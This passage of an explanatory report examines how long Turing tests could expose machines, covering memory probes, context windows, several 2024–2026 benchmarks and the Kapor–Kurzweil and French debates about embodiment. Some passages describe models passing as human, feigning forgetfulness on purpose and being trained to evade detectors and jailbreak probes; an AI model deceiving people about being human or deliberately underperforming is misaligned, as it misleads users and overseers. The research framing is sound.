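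These training sessions were short, and a specialist might train for months. Jones and Bergen propose testing whether practice with feedback helps, and whether interrogators can learn the techniques that were associated with high accuracy. But developers can use the same findings to make models harder to detect. A developer who knows that jailbreaks expose models can train a model to respond to them with the puzzlement a person would show, and can correct excessive slang just as easily.

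Zhang and colleagues expect an "arms race" between imitators and detectors. An interrogator's expertise would then go out of date, and having identified last year's model would be only limited evidence that the same interrogator could identify this year's. Barnett's long test accounts for this by requiring experts on current AI systems, but it does not specify whether they may practise against the machine they will face, or whether its developers may rehearse it against experts beforehand. If only the developers could prepare in this way, the machine would have an advantage that two hours of questioning might not overcome.

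## What can hours of questioning show about memory, consistency and learning?

In a two-hour test, unlike a five-minute one, an interrogator can wait an hour before returning to a subject. This lets them check what a candidate remembers, whether its story is consistent and whether it can use something it has just learned. Nobody has published a two-hour Turing test of a current model, so the evidence on how a machine would perform comes mainly from memory benchmarks and games with unfamiliar rules.

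### Three probes that need time

An interrogator can mention a detail early in the conversation and test later whether the candidate uses it. For example, she might say that her brother Tom can't eat walnuts, then an hour and several subjects later say that he is visiting on Sunday and ask for a cake recipe. A candidate that suggests coffee and walnut cake has either lost the detail or failed to see that it matters. Asking outright what Tom can't eat would be an easier test, because the question makes clear which detail is needed. She can also ask for the name of Tom's wife, whom she has never mentioned, to see whether the candidate invents a name.

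Cross-checking can expose an invented life story. Suppose a candidate claims in October 2026 to be 34 and to have moved to Leeds at 12, then later describes watching the 2002 World Cup with classmates in Leeds. A 34-year-old would have been nine or ten that summer, so at least one of the claims must be wrong.

The opportunities for such conflicts grow faster than the story does. A story with 20 stated facts contains 190 pairs of facts, and one with 80 contains 3,160. Most pairs could never conflict, but an interrogator who keeps asking for dates, places and names gives a candidate who is inventing the answers many more chances for a contradiction. People also misdate events in their own lives, so a single contradiction is weak evidence that the candidate is a machine.

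In a teaching probe, the interrogator invents a game or notation, explains it, and later tests it in a changed form. She might say that an underscore reverses everything before it, so "A B _ C D" means B, A, C, D. An hour later she changes the rule so that the underscore reverses everything after it, and the same string means A, B, D, C. A candidate that has only memorised the earlier example will give the old answer.

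### How a language model keeps track of a conversation

Training sets a language model's weights, the numbers that determine how it responds to text. The weights normally stay fixed while people use the model, so it does not store a conversation in them. Instead, the software around the model supplies the earlier messages again before each reply. As long as the whole conversation fits in the context window, the model can still read about Tom's walnuts an hour later.

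When a conversation outgrows the context window, the software has to leave something out. It can delete the oldest messages or replace them with a summary, a method OpenAI calls compaction. With a summary, the software keeps the detail about walnuts only if the summary includes it. Software can also keep an external memory, a store of notes or past messages that it searches when a new message arrives. When someone asks for a cake recipe, that search has to find the note about Tom.

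An invented life story constrains the model only through the text it can still read. Many current models also write private reasoning before each reply, and some software discards it afterwards. If the interrogator asks the model to think of an animal and then asks yes-or-no questions about it, the model may choose an otter in its private reasoning but have no record of that choice by the next question. Its answers could then, taken together, fit no animal.

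The model can learn the underscore rule the same way, by reading the explanation and applying it without any change to its weights. Researchers call this in-context learning. The model loses the rule when the conversation ends unless the software saves it, so the probe provides little evidence about whether the model could learn a job over several weeks.

### How much text is two hours?

Two people who each type 40 words a minute for two hours produce 9,600 words, or about 13,000 tokens. The table gives totals for longer interviews and compares them with a context window of a million tokens.

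| Typing time | Words | Tokens | Share of a million-token window |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 hours (one interview in the Kapor–Kurzweil bet) | 9,600 | 13,000 | 1.3% |
| 18 hours (all nine of the machine's interviews in three trials) | 86,400 | 115,000 | 12% |
| 40 hours (a working week) | 192,000 | 256,000 | 26% |
| 168 hours (a week without a break) | 806,400 | 1,075,000 | 108% |

These figures are close to the maximum for people typing at that speed, because they leave out time spent reading or thinking. If the two took turns, they would produce half as much text.

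A context window of a million tokens is common among the leading models of 2026. *DiG-bench* (Battleday, Sandbrink and colleagues, 2026) lists that size for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 and Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 also supports a million tokens, although the Amazon service used in the study limited it to 272,000. Beam AI, a company that sells AI agents, lists 1.05 million for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra.

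Forty hours of typing would nearly fill a context window of 272,000 tokens, but only a quarter of one that holds a million. A two-hour interview therefore tests how well a machine uses its memory, but hardly tests how much it can hold.

Private reasoning could fill the context window much sooner than the conversation alone. At the pace of Jones and Bergen's 15-minute games, a candidate sends about 88 messages in two hours. If a model wrote 1,000 tokens of reasoning before each message and the software kept them all, the reasoning would total 88,000 tokens, nearly seven times as much as the conversation. Over 40 hours it would reach 1.76 million. A week-long interview could test how much a model can hold in context as well as how well it uses that context, and the machine's developers would have to decide what to discard.

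### Finding the right detail

A model can have a detail in its context window and still fail to use it. The benchmark *LongMemEval* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2024) measures this with 500 questions about a user's past chats with an assistant. The questions test five abilities: recalling a detail, combining details from several chats, working out when things happened, noticing that a fact has changed, and declining to answer when the user never gave the information. An interrogator could test all five by planting details about Tom.

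The benchmark's simulated user hides facts in conversation, much as a careful interrogator would. It might ask for help with car insurance and mention only in passing that the car is new. The researchers then mixed the relevant chats with unrelated ones to make histories of about 115,000 tokens, the same amount of text as all nine of the machine's interviews in a session of the bet.

GPT-4o answered 87 per cent of the questions correctly when it received only the relevant chats, and 61 per cent when it had to read the whole chat history. Meta's Llama 3.1 70B fell from 74 to 33 per cent. Both models could answer most of the questions from the relevant chats alone, so the surrounding text caused much of the drop in accuracy.

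In August 2024, Wu and colleagues also tested commercial assistants on 97 of the questions, using histories about a tenth as long, or roughly the amount of text in a two-hour interview. GPT-4o answered 92 per cent correctly when it read the complete history. ChatGPT, running the same model but relying on facts it had saved from earlier chats, answered 58 per cent correctly. It tended to overwrite important information as the chats went on.

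These results suggest that a break could test memory more severely than another hour of questioning. In one unbroken interview, the machine can reread the whole conversation. If the interrogator returned the next day in a new conversation, the machine might have to rely on saved notes alone. Since the rules of the bet leave room for such a break, its committee could make the memory test much harder without lengthening the interview.

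Newer systems do better, although the figures are not directly comparable. *Beyond Recall* (2026) reports scores of 68 to 85 per cent for memory systems on LongMemEval, depending on the provider, the model and the version of the test. A system that remembered 85 per cent of planted details would miss three out of 20, as might a human foil who could not scroll back through the chat.

Current models also score well on GraphWalks, a test in which the model must trace links between points that fill its context. Hindustan Times' *Google takes aim in frontier AI race as Gemini 4 Argon leads* reports 99.7 per cent for Google's Gemini 4 Argon, 98.7 for GPT-6 Astra and 90.6 for Claude Opus 5.5. Such models are unlikely to fail when an interrogator asks for one fact from 13,000 tokens.

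However, in GraphWalks the model knows it must follow the links, whereas in the recipe probe it has to notice without being asked that an old remark matters. LongMemEval is closer to the recipe probe, but *Beyond Recall* points out that every answer in LongMemEval is something a person literally said. An interrogator could test for more than that, for instance by talking about several films she loved or hated and asking an hour later whether she would enjoy another one. To answer, a candidate would need to have formed some idea of her taste.

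### When information arrives in pieces

Conversation can also make a model worse at problems it could otherwise solve. In *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation*, Laban and Hayashi (2025) gave 15 models tasks such as writing code, querying a database and solving mathematics problems. The models received the instructions either all at once or in pieces, with another language model playing the user and releasing at most one piece per message. Across more than 200,000 simulated conversations, average performance fell from 90 per cent with the full instructions to 65 per cent with the pieces.

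In one problem, Jay can make 20 snowballs an hour and wants 60. In the last piece, the user adds that two snowballs melt every 15 minutes. A model that answers before this arrives will say three hours. Melting removes eight snowballs an hour, which leaves a gain of 12, so the right answer is five hours. Laban and Hayashi found that models often guessed too early and then relied too heavily on the guess.

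Most of the decline came from lower reliability. The models' best attempts were only slightly worse than before, but the gap between their best and worst attempts grew considerably. An interrogator who gives a machine one such problem could see it at its best or its worst, and would not know which.

The study is weaker evidence about long tests than its title suggests. Performance already fell in two-turn conversations, so the cause was that information arrived in pieces, rather than the length of the conversation. The study also did not test people in the same conversations, and people often cling to a first guess too. The models date from 2025 or earlier, with Gemini 2.5 Pro among the best of them.

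Liu, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Intent Mismatch Causes LLMs to Get Lost in Multi-Turn Conversation*, argue that the fall happens because models misjudge what the user wants, not because they lack ability. They report that a method for correcting this considerably reduced the fall across various models. Their explanation fits the snowball case, where an assistant that answers at once may be trying to help a user who seems to have finished. But a person would ask whether there was anything else, and judging when to ask is part of being competent at conversation, so the failure would still count against the machine in an interview even if the explanation is right.

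The finding suggests a simple technique for a teaching probe. The interrogator explains half the rules of a game, asks for a prediction, and then gives a rule that makes the prediction wrong. The test is whether the candidate works out the position again or defends its first answer.

### Keeping a character

The invented person also has to keep the same manner for two hours. Researchers call it persona drift when a model gradually slips out of the character its prompt describes. The models in the X-TURING experiments showed one form of it by growing wordier.

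An interrogator could look for drift by comparing the candidate's messages from the first ten minutes with those from the last ten. Changes in tone alone would be weak evidence that the candidate is a machine, because people also get bored, relaxed or irritable over two hours. A machine that was as cheerful after eighty questions as after the first might seem less human than one whose tone had changed.

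Drift and contradiction also need different remedies. A developer can keep the style steady by repeating the persona prompt before every reply. But the prompt doesn't contain details the candidate invented during the conversation, such as the date of a move to Leeds. To keep those details consistent, the software has to store the candidate's earlier answers, and the model has to check each new answer against them.

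### Being told a rule and finding one

*DiG-bench* measures how much harder it is for a model to discover rules than to follow them. It has 70 text games, most of which show only about a line at a time. The player must work out both the rules and the aim by trying things. In one game, lilies grow only on the graves of roses. In another, stepping over an underscore reverses the order in which the player must reach the goals.

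Gemini 3.1 Pro won 18 of the 70 games. When Battleday and colleagues added a short description of the rules and the winning condition, but no advice on strategy, it won 69. The model could therefore play nearly all of the games once it had the rules, but could work out the rules of only about a quarter of them on its own.

An interrogator who states the underscore rule and asks the candidate to apply it tests an ability that a model from early 2026 already had almost completely. She would learn more by showing a few strings with their meanings and letting the candidate ask for others, without ever stating the rule. The games would suit a chat window, since each move is a single character.

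Claude Opus 5, the strongest model in the main comparison, won 50 games. At least one model won in nine of the 20 games in the two hardest groups. These runs took place between May and August 2026, before the release of GPT-6 Astra, so a newer model might win more. Most models also played each game only once.

At least one person won each of the 70 games at the first attempt, sometimes after more than an hour of play. This doesn't establish a clear human advantage, because the players came partly from puzzle-solving communities and the paper gives no success rate for them. An ordinary human foil could easily fail the harder games, and if both candidates fail, the interrogator learns nothing about which is the machine.

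### The rise in ARC-AGI-3 scores

Progress has been much faster on a better-known test of learning unfamiliar rules. *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), a paper by the ARC Prize Foundation, introduced a set of puzzle games played on a 64-by-64 grid of coloured cells. Players receive no instructions and are not told the aim. The games require no language or general knowledge, only basic ideas such as objects, shapes and gravity.

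For each level, the scorers divide the human baseline number of actions by the machine's number and square the result. If people need 10 actions and the machine needs 100, the machine scores 1 per cent for that level. A low score can therefore mean that a system fails to finish or that it finishes with far more actions than people need. Later levels count for more in the overall score.

When the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark came out in March 2026, the best model, Claude Opus 4.6, scored 0.50 per cent. In September, GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7 per cent on the Standard harness, according to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*. A harness is the software that connects a model to a test, and the Standard one lets every model carry forward only the notes it writes. Astra scored up to 99.9 per cent on a harness that also kept its private reasoning and compacted long conversations.

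The low scores earlier in the year were partly due to forgetting. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reports that the official harness discarded GPT-5.6 Sol's private reasoning after every action, so the model had to work out the game again each time. The harness also deleted the oldest messages once the text passed 175,000 characters. When the reasoning was kept and compaction was switched on, the model's score on the public games rose from 13.3 to 38.3 per cent. OpenAI had an interest in the higher figure, but ARC Prize's results for Astra show a gap in the same direction.

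Retaining its reasoning made more difference to Astra's score than reasoning effort did. On the Standard harness, Astra scored from 17.5 per cent at low effort to 62.7 per cent at the maximum. With retained reasoning, it scored at least 96.7 per cent at every setting. A machine in a long interview could also seem slow to learn because its developers had chosen to discard its earlier reasoning.

The deletion limit would hardly matter in a two-hour chat. At about six characters a word, including spaces, two hours of typing produces about 58,000 characters, and the software would start deleting messages only after six hours. But discarding the machine's reasoning could affect its answers as early as the second reply.

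Researchers also disagree about whether the games' appearance held models back. Battleday and colleagues translated five of the games into text and found that Gemini 3.1 Pro beat all of them in about as many steps as people took, although it had scored only 0.40 per cent on the original benchmark. They concluded that part of the difficulty was perceptual. *ARC-AGI-3* argues that perception was not the obstacle, because a hand-built strategy raised Opus 4.6 from zero to 97.1 per cent on a version of one game. But the same strategy left it at zero on another game, so neither result settles the question for all the games. Both suggest that the March 2026 scores understated how well models could learn rules presented in a suitable form.

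Astra's results are strong evidence that a model can learn within a conversation. With its reasoning retained, it used fewer actions than the median successful human on 96 per cent of levels. It also invented a compact notation for its notes, writing "extend8 to3; retract10 to2" for a sequence of changes to two coloured mechanisms. An interrogator would probably fail to expose such a system by teaching it a small notation.

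ARC Prize's claim that humans can solve every game means only that at least two of the ten people who tried each game completed it. OpenAI estimates that the average human tester scored 48 per cent on the public games. ARC Prize does not claim that Astra is AGI, because the games have fixed rules and definite goals, whereas the real world is open-ended.

Success on these games may also not carry over to others. A system called Prime Agent, running Claude Opus 5, scored 95.5 per cent on the public ARC-AGI-3 games, but on the two hardest groups in *DiG-bench* it did no better than Opus 5 with the basic software. A game that an interrogator invents on the day has an advantage over any published benchmark, because nobody can have practised it.

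### Remembering too well

A machine can also reveal that it isn't human by remembering more than a person could. Schug and Lake (2026), in *Are they human?*, used this to detect language models posing as participants in online research. They gave people and language models a serial recall task, which involves seeing a list of items and repeating it in order. Using a statistical model of human memory, they could distinguish the two groups even when the language models were told to imitate the limits of human working memory.

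Language models can perform much better than people on memory tasks. *Simulating Human Memory with Language Models* (2026) compared the two on ten such tasks, and the models were nearly perfect on all of them. They repeated lists of up to 20 digits without a mistake, while people managed 6.88 digits on average. Telling the models to behave like human participants, or reminding them of the limits of human memory, generally made little difference.

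A model can imitate the limits of human memory by stopping after seven digits, but it is harder to make the mistakes a person would make. *Analyzing Memory Effects in Large Language Models* (2025) found that models reproduce several patterns of human memory but are more accurate than people and less affected by interference between similar items.

An interrogator could test for false memories. In a classic experiment, people study a list of related words such as "bed", "rest", "tired" and "dream", and many later remember seeing "sleep", which was not on the list. *Can an LLM dream?* (2026) reports that people in the original study accepted the missing word about as often as words they had seen, and that GPT-4, in another experiment, accepted it only 11 per cent of the time. The interrogator could type such a list, change the subject for a while, and then ask whether "sleep" was on it.

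Limiting a machine's memory does not automatically make it forget like a person. *Can an LLM dream?* tested an agent that kept its memories in a text of limited size and rewrote them each simulated night. The agent never accepted the missing word. The size limit made it lose details but never a whole item. With an undamaged memory, it remembered material from ten nights earlier about as well as material from the night before, whereas people usually remember less as time passes.

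Developers can improve on this. *Simulating Human Memory with Language Models* describes an agent called COMPACTOR, which forces a language model to work through a small, human-like memory store. Its scores came much closer to those of people, especially on digit lists and other working-memory tasks. A developer preparing for a long Turing test could add something similar.

Human foils in a chat can usually scroll up and copy the list, so perfect recall would not mark a participant as a machine. The probe would work only if the organiser hid earlier messages from the foils. Interrogators in the bet would also have to notice the pattern unaided, probably from only a few lists, whereas Schug and Lake used statistical modelling to separate the groups.

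### Which failures show missing competence?

One way to judge a failure is to ask whether it would matter if the machine were not pretending to be human. Suggesting a walnut cake for Tom would matter a great deal, because an assistant that forgets an allergy could hurt somebody. So would supplying a name for a wife nobody had mentioned. Repeating 20 digits perfectly or rejecting "sleep" when it was not on the list would not be a defect in an assistant, and these answers expose the machine only because they are unlike a person's.

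Contradictions in an invented childhood are harder to classify. A machine needs such a story only when it pretends to be human, so it could be excellent at its work and still be bad at this. But drafting a contract or planning a project also requires keeping a long set of statements consistent. An interrogator could test that skill without the life story, for example by planning an imaginary wedding with the machine and changing the number of guests an hour later. A competent planner would see that the tables, the food and the budget had to change as well.

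Follow-up questions can narrow down the cause of a failure. If the candidate suggests the walnut cake, the interrogator might ask whether everyone coming on Sunday can eat it. If the candidate then remembers Tom, it still had the detail but had not thought to use it. If it still sees no problem, it may have lost the detail, perhaps because a summary left it out. The second failure may be easier to fix, since the developers might only need to change the software around the model.

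Deliberate mistakes make all of this less certain. A machine imitating a forgetful person may pretend to forget Tom's walnuts, just as Turing's imagined machine gets a sum wrong. Nobody can tell from the interview alone whether the machine couldn't remember or was pretending. After the verdicts, an organiser could give the same system the same conversation without its persona prompt and ask the question again several times. If it answered correctly every time, its memory was probably sound and the persona had caused the mistake.

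## Will machines fail because they have no body and no human life?

Kapor bet against the machine because he thought that people know many things only from having bodies and living among other people. He expected that somebody could identify a machine without such a life by asking about those things. If he is right, a long test mainly measures how closely a machine's past resembles a human's.

### Kapor's case

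Kapor (2002), in *Why I Think I Will Win*, described people as embodied creatures who constantly perceive and act on their surroundings, and whose feelings set the limits of what they can think. He argued that a computer has no sense organs or feelings, so it cannot have the experiences that people spend much of their time talking about, and that a clever judge would ask about them.

Kapor's best point was about how a machine could get the knowledge it needed. Kurzweil expected computers to learn by reading scanned books. Kapor replied that people learn mainly from experience and add book learning on top, and that most of what they know about bodies, perception and emotion is "never written down". A machine that had read a whole library might win quiz shows, but a judge would soon find the gaps.

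The argument is stronger without Kapor's remarks about consciousness, which no text interview could check. Its remaining claim is that a machine learns from records, that the records omit much of what people know, and that an interrogator can ask about what they omit. Suppose she asks what the candidate would do if a phone rang in their back pocket while they were carrying a full mug of tea up a dark staircase. Few people have written about this, but anyone who has climbed stairs can picture it and say they would let the phone ring.

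However, Kapor did not separate knowledge that nobody has written down from knowledge that nobody can put into words. An interrogator cannot use the second kind, because the human foil cannot type it either. A cyclist who doesn't know how they balance may describe balancing as vaguely as a machine that has never ridden a bicycle. His argument therefore depends on things that people can say when asked but rarely write down.

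### Kurzweil's reply

Kurzweil (2002), in *Response to Mitchell Kapor's "Why I Think I Will Win"*, agreed that emotion is at least as basic as reasoning, and called responding to it the most complex thing people do. But he expected engineers to work out how the brain does this and build machines that could do it too, with bodies that were either physical or in virtual reality. As for consciousness, the Turing test measures performance, so a machine only has to reflect on itself and others as well as a person does.

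Kurzweil thought the point about book learning was Kapor's most compelling. He answered that machines would also learn by dealing with people directly and by observing huge amounts of human interaction on the web. He conceded that having to invent a life story would be a handicap, and thought a machine would need to exceed human intelligence to pass the test.

Neither man foresaw how the first convincing imitators would learn. GPT-4.5 learned largely from text, the method Kapor expected to fail. It had no body, and OpenAI did not copy its design from a scanned brain, yet interrogators in Jones and Bergen's five-minute games chose it over real people as the human. Its training text included much more than books, though, because people write online about their stomach aches, divorces and burnt dinners. Far more of ordinary life is in writing now than in 2002.

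In the games reported in *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test*, questions about human experience were among the least useful, the opposite of what Kapor would have expected. However, those games lasted five minutes and used untrained interrogators, unlike the test he had in mind.

### What a missing body might prevent

People who say that a machine needs a body may mean that without one it cannot understand its own words, will give answers noticeably different from a person's, or cannot do physical work. Only the second claim predicts that the machine will fail a text interview. A machine might discuss shoelaces well without understanding what a shoelace is or being able to tie one.

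The cognitive scientist Stevan Harnad is best known for the claim about understanding. He compared a computer that handles only words to someone trying to learn Chinese from a dictionary written entirely in Chinese. Every definition leads to more words, never to the things they stand for. People escape this circle because they can see, touch and use some of those things. Harnad calls the connection between words and things grounding.

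Around 1990 Stevan Harnad proposed a harder test, the Total Turing Test, which adds everything a person can do with objects and other people, so the candidate has to be a robot. An interrogator could hand it a shoe and ask it to tie the lace, or send it to fetch the red cup from the next room. Metaculus's question about general AI includes a small part of this by requiring a system to assemble a model car.

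Harnad also thought that a machine might need bodily abilities to hold a good conversation, even if the test never called on them directly. Language models have made that less likely. In *Language writ large* (2025), he writes that they have no grounding in the senses or in action, yet often produce text that nobody can tell from a person's. He suggests that some of their apparent depth comes from constraints built into language itself. He could still be right that they do not understand what they write, but that no longer gives much reason to expect them to fail an interview.

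### French's rating games

*Subcognition and the Limits of the Turing Test* (French, 1990) gives the most detailed argument that a machine without a body would reveal itself through its answers. Robert French, a psychologist, agreed with Turing that any machine able to pass the test would be intelligent, but he thought that only something that had experienced the world as people do could pass.

French proposed asking "subcognitive" questions, which reveal the unconscious associations people build up over a lifetime. The interrogator first puts the questions to a sample of people from the same culture. She then asks both candidates the same questions and identifies the human as the one whose answers are closer to the sample's average.

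One version of this argument uses reaction times. People recognise "butter" as a word faster if they have just seen "bread", because one idea activates the other. French thought a machine could not know the strength of all such links without having lived a human life. This test would hardly work in an ordinary chat, since the effect lasts a fraction of a second and typing a reply takes much longer. Software can also delay a machine's replies by any amount.

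French's rating games require only typed numbers as answers. In one, the candidate rates invented words from 0 to 10, such as "Flugly" as a child's name for a teddy bear and as the surname of a glamorous film star. French thought most people would find it plausible for the bear, because it suggests "snugly", "cuddly" and the Ugly Duckling, but hopeless for the star. A machine cannot look up an invented word, and the supply of new ones is practically endless.

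In another game, which uses ordinary words, French proposed rating grand pianos as wheelbarrows, purses as weapons, and dry leaves as hiding places. He suggested about 4 out of 10 for the leaves. No dictionary definition of leaves includes hiding, but many people remember piles of autumn leaves from childhood.

French argued that these questions cannot be banned as unfair, because they cannot be separated from the rest of the test. Analogies, jokes and judgements about poetry depend on the same associations. Even the position of a person's eyes affects these associations. If somebody had eyes on their knees, crawling, cycling and wearing long trousers would all mean something different to them, and enough questions would reveal the difference.

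French did not think that such a failure would count against the machine's intelligence. He imagined two philosophers on an island where seagulls are the only flying animals. They certify that something can fly only if they cannot tell it from a seagull on radar, so helicopters and bats would fail. In his view the Turing test has the same fault, because it tests specifically for human intelligence. He and Kapor expected the machine to fail for much the same reason, but French would have learned little about its intelligence from the result.

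### Answering French from word counts

In *Answering Subcognitive Turing Test Questions*, Turney (2001) tried some of French's questions on a simple program that used a search engine covering about 350 million web pages. To rate coconut shells as musical instruments, the program found how many pages mentioned coconut shells (1,880) and how many of those had "musical instruments" within ten words (5). Turney then converted the proportions to a scale from 1 to 10.

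Coconut shells scored 10, radios 4 and banana peels 1. "Flugly" scored 10 as a name for a teddy bear, 2 for an accountant in a W. C. Fields film and 1 for a glamorous actress, the same order French had given. The program gave the smells of newly cut grass and fresh bread 10, and the smell of the ocean 7.

Some of these scores rested on little or no evidence. The program looked for words beginning with "Flu" near "actress" and found one page, about an advertising campaign for milk, where the matching word was "Fluid". A wet bath towel and a hospital corridor each got 5 for smell because the program found no page that called either nice or bad. Turney chose the searches himself, though he allowed only one attempt per question, and he checked the answers only with an informal survey.

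*Why co-occurrence information alone is not sufficient to answer subcognitive questions*, the reply from French's side, argued that the program failed on even simple questions of this type because it could not account for context or how the words in a question were related. A clever interrogator would therefore still unmask a computer that used it. This criticism of counting words was fair, but it applies less to a language model, which responds to the whole question.

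Turney's basic idea, that text contains traces of experience even where nobody set out to describe it, has held up better than his program. A language model learns by predicting what comes next in a text. To predict how a story continues after somebody steps barefoot on a plastic brick, it has to assign a high probability to a cry of pain. It can learn a great deal about feet, floors and pain from millions of such sentences, without having feet or feeling pain.

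No one seems to have published results from trying French's games on a recent language model. The experiment would be inexpensive, but researchers would have to invent new words, because French's examples have been on the web for years and a model's training data may include his answers.

### What blind people know about colour

People blind from birth show how much language can teach about a missing sense. According to *Consensus Paper* (2023), a review of research on abstract concepts, many of them know that red is closer to orange than to green and that colours form a circle. They can also reason about why an object has a certain colour. *Early Production of Imperceptible Words by Infants and Toddlers* (2025) cites research in which blind and sighted adults gave almost identical judgements of the similarity in meaning between visual words, such as "sparkle" and "glimpse".

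Blind people's knowledge of colour is less complete where people have less reason to mention it. *Adjectives improve color perception in visually impaired people through multisensory stimulation* (2026) notes that blind and sighted people agree more about the colours of bananas and stop signs than about those of manufactured things whose colour, unlike a stop sign's, has no purpose.

*Haptic Compensation in Blind People's Conceptual Representations* (2025) describes other gaps. In one study, blind and sighted people agreed that elephants and rhinos are larger than bears and cows, but only the sighted participants judged bears to be larger than cows. In another, most blind participants could name the colours of fruit and vegetables accurately but did not use colour when sorting them into groups.

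The sorting result suggests that Kapor's interrogator might learn more from a task in which a sighted person would use colour without being told to than from asking the colour of a banana. That question would reveal nothing, since anyone can learn the answer from other people.

Blind people are only partly comparable to machines, because they can touch, hear, smell and move about, and they grow up among people who can see. Their example shows that language can make up for much of one missing sense, but a text-only model lacks all of them. An interrogator could also mistake a blind candidate for a machine because of gaps in the candidate's visual knowledge.

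### Where language models match human ratings

In *Large language models without grounding recover non-sensorimotor but not sensorimotor features*, Xu, Peng and colleagues (2025) asked OpenAI's GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 and Google's PaLM and Gemini to rate about 4,442 words on 18 scales. Seven scales covered properties such as how pleasant, exciting or concrete a word's meaning is. Six covered the senses, such as how much people experience a flower by smelling it. The other five covered actions with parts of the body, such as the hands or legs.

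Thousands of people had already rated the same words. The researchers checked whether each model agreed with individual people less than those people agreed with one another. The table counts the comparisons in which they found no evidence that the model agreed less.

| Type of scale | All four models | GPT-4 alone |
|---|---|---|
| Emotion, concreteness and similar | 16 of 28 | 7 of 7 |
| Senses | 4 of 24 | 4 of 6 |
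| Bodily action | 2 of 20 | 2 of 5 |

The models came closest to people on the scales that did not mention the body and did worst on bodily action, as Kapor would have predicted. But GPT-4 produced every match on the senses and bodily action, so the poor totals there partly reflect three weaker models.

An earlier version of the study, *Does Conceptual Representation Require Embodiment?* (2023), measures the gap with a rank correlation, which is 1 if a model and the average person put all the words in the same order and 0 if their orders are unrelated. GPT-4 scored above 0.90 for pleasantness but only 0.58 for actions with the foot or leg. If the ratings roughly follow bell curves, GPT-4 and the average person would agree on which of two random words is more pleasant at least 86 per cent of the time, but on which involves the foot or leg more only about 70 per cent of the time.

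Training on images seems to help. Ciaccio and Rinaldi (2025), in *Refining the multimodality of semantic representations*, point out that GPT-4 and Gemini, which had trained on images as well as text, did better on scales related to vision. In the earlier version, GPT-4 scored 0.76 on the visual scale and GPT-3.5 only 0.27. However, Gemini did not match people on any of the sensory scales, so images alone are not enough. Ciaccio and Rinaldi also consider it an open question how much sensory experience language already contains.

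These models are old by 2026 standards, but newer ones still agree with people slightly less than groups of people agree with each other. *The Grounding Gap* (Chlapanis, Menis Mastromichalakis and Papadimitriou, 2026) tested 21 models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, on 751 nouns and 14 scales covering the senses, movement, emotion, social life and quantity. The best model's average correlation with human ratings was 0.76, compared with an estimated 0.89 between groups of people. Larger models did better, so this gap may continue to shrink.

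Developers can also train a model to rate words more like people do. Wu, Conde and colleagues (2026) did this with OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini in *How Does Fine-Tuning Improve Sensorimotor Representations in Large Language Models?* They used ratings of how words relate to the senses and bodily action to compare how similar words were to each other for the model and for people. Training on human ratings raised the model's correlation with people on English words from 0.19 to 0.72. Training on Dutch ratings instead raised the correlation on English words to 0.58, so the model had not just memorized answers.

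This weakens French's rating games as a test, because a developer could poll people just as his interrogator does and train the model on the results. The benefit of training on ratings may shrink or disappear in ordinary conversation, where nobody asks for a number. When Wu and colleagues trained the model on similar information as questions and answers, its ratings improved only slightly.

### What comes to mind unprompted

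The strongest recent evidence for Kapor comes from a task without scales. Chlapanis and colleagues gave the 21 models 293 abstract nouns and asked for four properties, situations or associations for each. For "art", a person might think of a colourful painting, a favourite concert or a feeling of awe. The researchers sorted the responses into four categories: the senses and movement, feelings and other internal states, social life, and associations between words. They checked whether models and people used each category for the same nouns.

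The models mostly did not match people. The best model's average correlation with people was about 0.37, compared with an estimated 0.97 between groups of people. In a second experiment, with 236 abstract words and different categories, the best models reached about 0.33, compared with 0.91 for people. The models gave more word associations and fewer feelings than people did, and they resembled one another more than they resembled people. Larger models did not do reliably better.

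When asked, the models could say fairly accurately how far a word relates to emotion, but they did not bring up feelings when people would. Similarly, blind people could name the colours of fruit but did not sort fruit by colour. Direct questions alone would not have shown how the models differed from people, or how blind people differed from sighted people.

An interrogator would probably see a smaller gap than the one between 0.37 and 0.97. The higher figure compares the average responses of groups, and one person who lists four associations may be far from the average. The models also received the human participants' instructions, which asked them to give associations, not to imitate anyone. A persona prompt might change what they mention first.

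Developers may have another remedy, which is to adjust a model's internal activity directly. Chlapanis and colleagues found patterns of activity in Google's Gemma models connected with the senses and with social life. When they strengthened one of these patterns, the model produced more responses of that type. The models evidently already contained information they could use, although getting a model to mention feelings at the right moments is harder than getting it to mention them more often.

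### What one interrogator could notice

A difference that is obvious across thousands of words can be almost undetectable in one interview. French's method can show why. Suppose that people typically differ from the average rating by 2 points on his scale because tastes vary, and that the machine's slightly wrong associations typically move its ratings by 1 point. The interrogator adds up each candidate's squared differences from the average and picks the candidate with the smaller total as the human.

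The table shows how often she would be right against two kinds of machine. Both have the same error, but only one also has personal variation, which is as large as a person's. The figures are invented, and the calculation assumes bell curves and independent answers.

| Ratings requested | Machine that varies like a person | Machine without personal variation |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 54% | 30% |
| 10 | 63% | 2% |
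| 50 | 78% | Below 0.1% |
| 100 | 87% | Below 0.1% |

A single question identifies the machine that varies like a person only slightly more reliably than a coin toss, and ten questions are not much better. French had in mind 50 to 100 questions, which would expose this machine most of the time. An interrogator could easily fit them into two hours, since she can ask for several ratings in one message. A long test would help here only if she used it to repeat one kind of question many times.

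French's rule fails completely against the other machine, because that machine's ratings are closer to the average than a real person's. A language model trained on the writing of millions of people might behave like this. An interrogator who also knew how much people vary could catch it by looking for the candidate whose ratings are too typical, but French did not suggest this.

Few interrogators would prepare in this way. The Kapor–Kurzweil rules forbid help from machines, so an interrogator who did would have to poll people in advance and work out the totals by hand. Most interrogators would ask a handful of questions about food, grief or childhood and trust their impression of the answers, so they would be unlikely to notice a small mismatch.

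### Does intelligence need a body?

A machine might give itself away through its associations and still be highly intelligent. In February 2026 Eddy Keming Chen, Mikhail Belkin, Leon Bergen (not the Bergen who ran the Turing tests with Jones) and David Danks of the University of California San Diego argued in Nature that, by reasonable standards, current language models already have general intelligence. They distinguish what intelligence requires from what people happen to have through evolution, and argue that it does not require a body.

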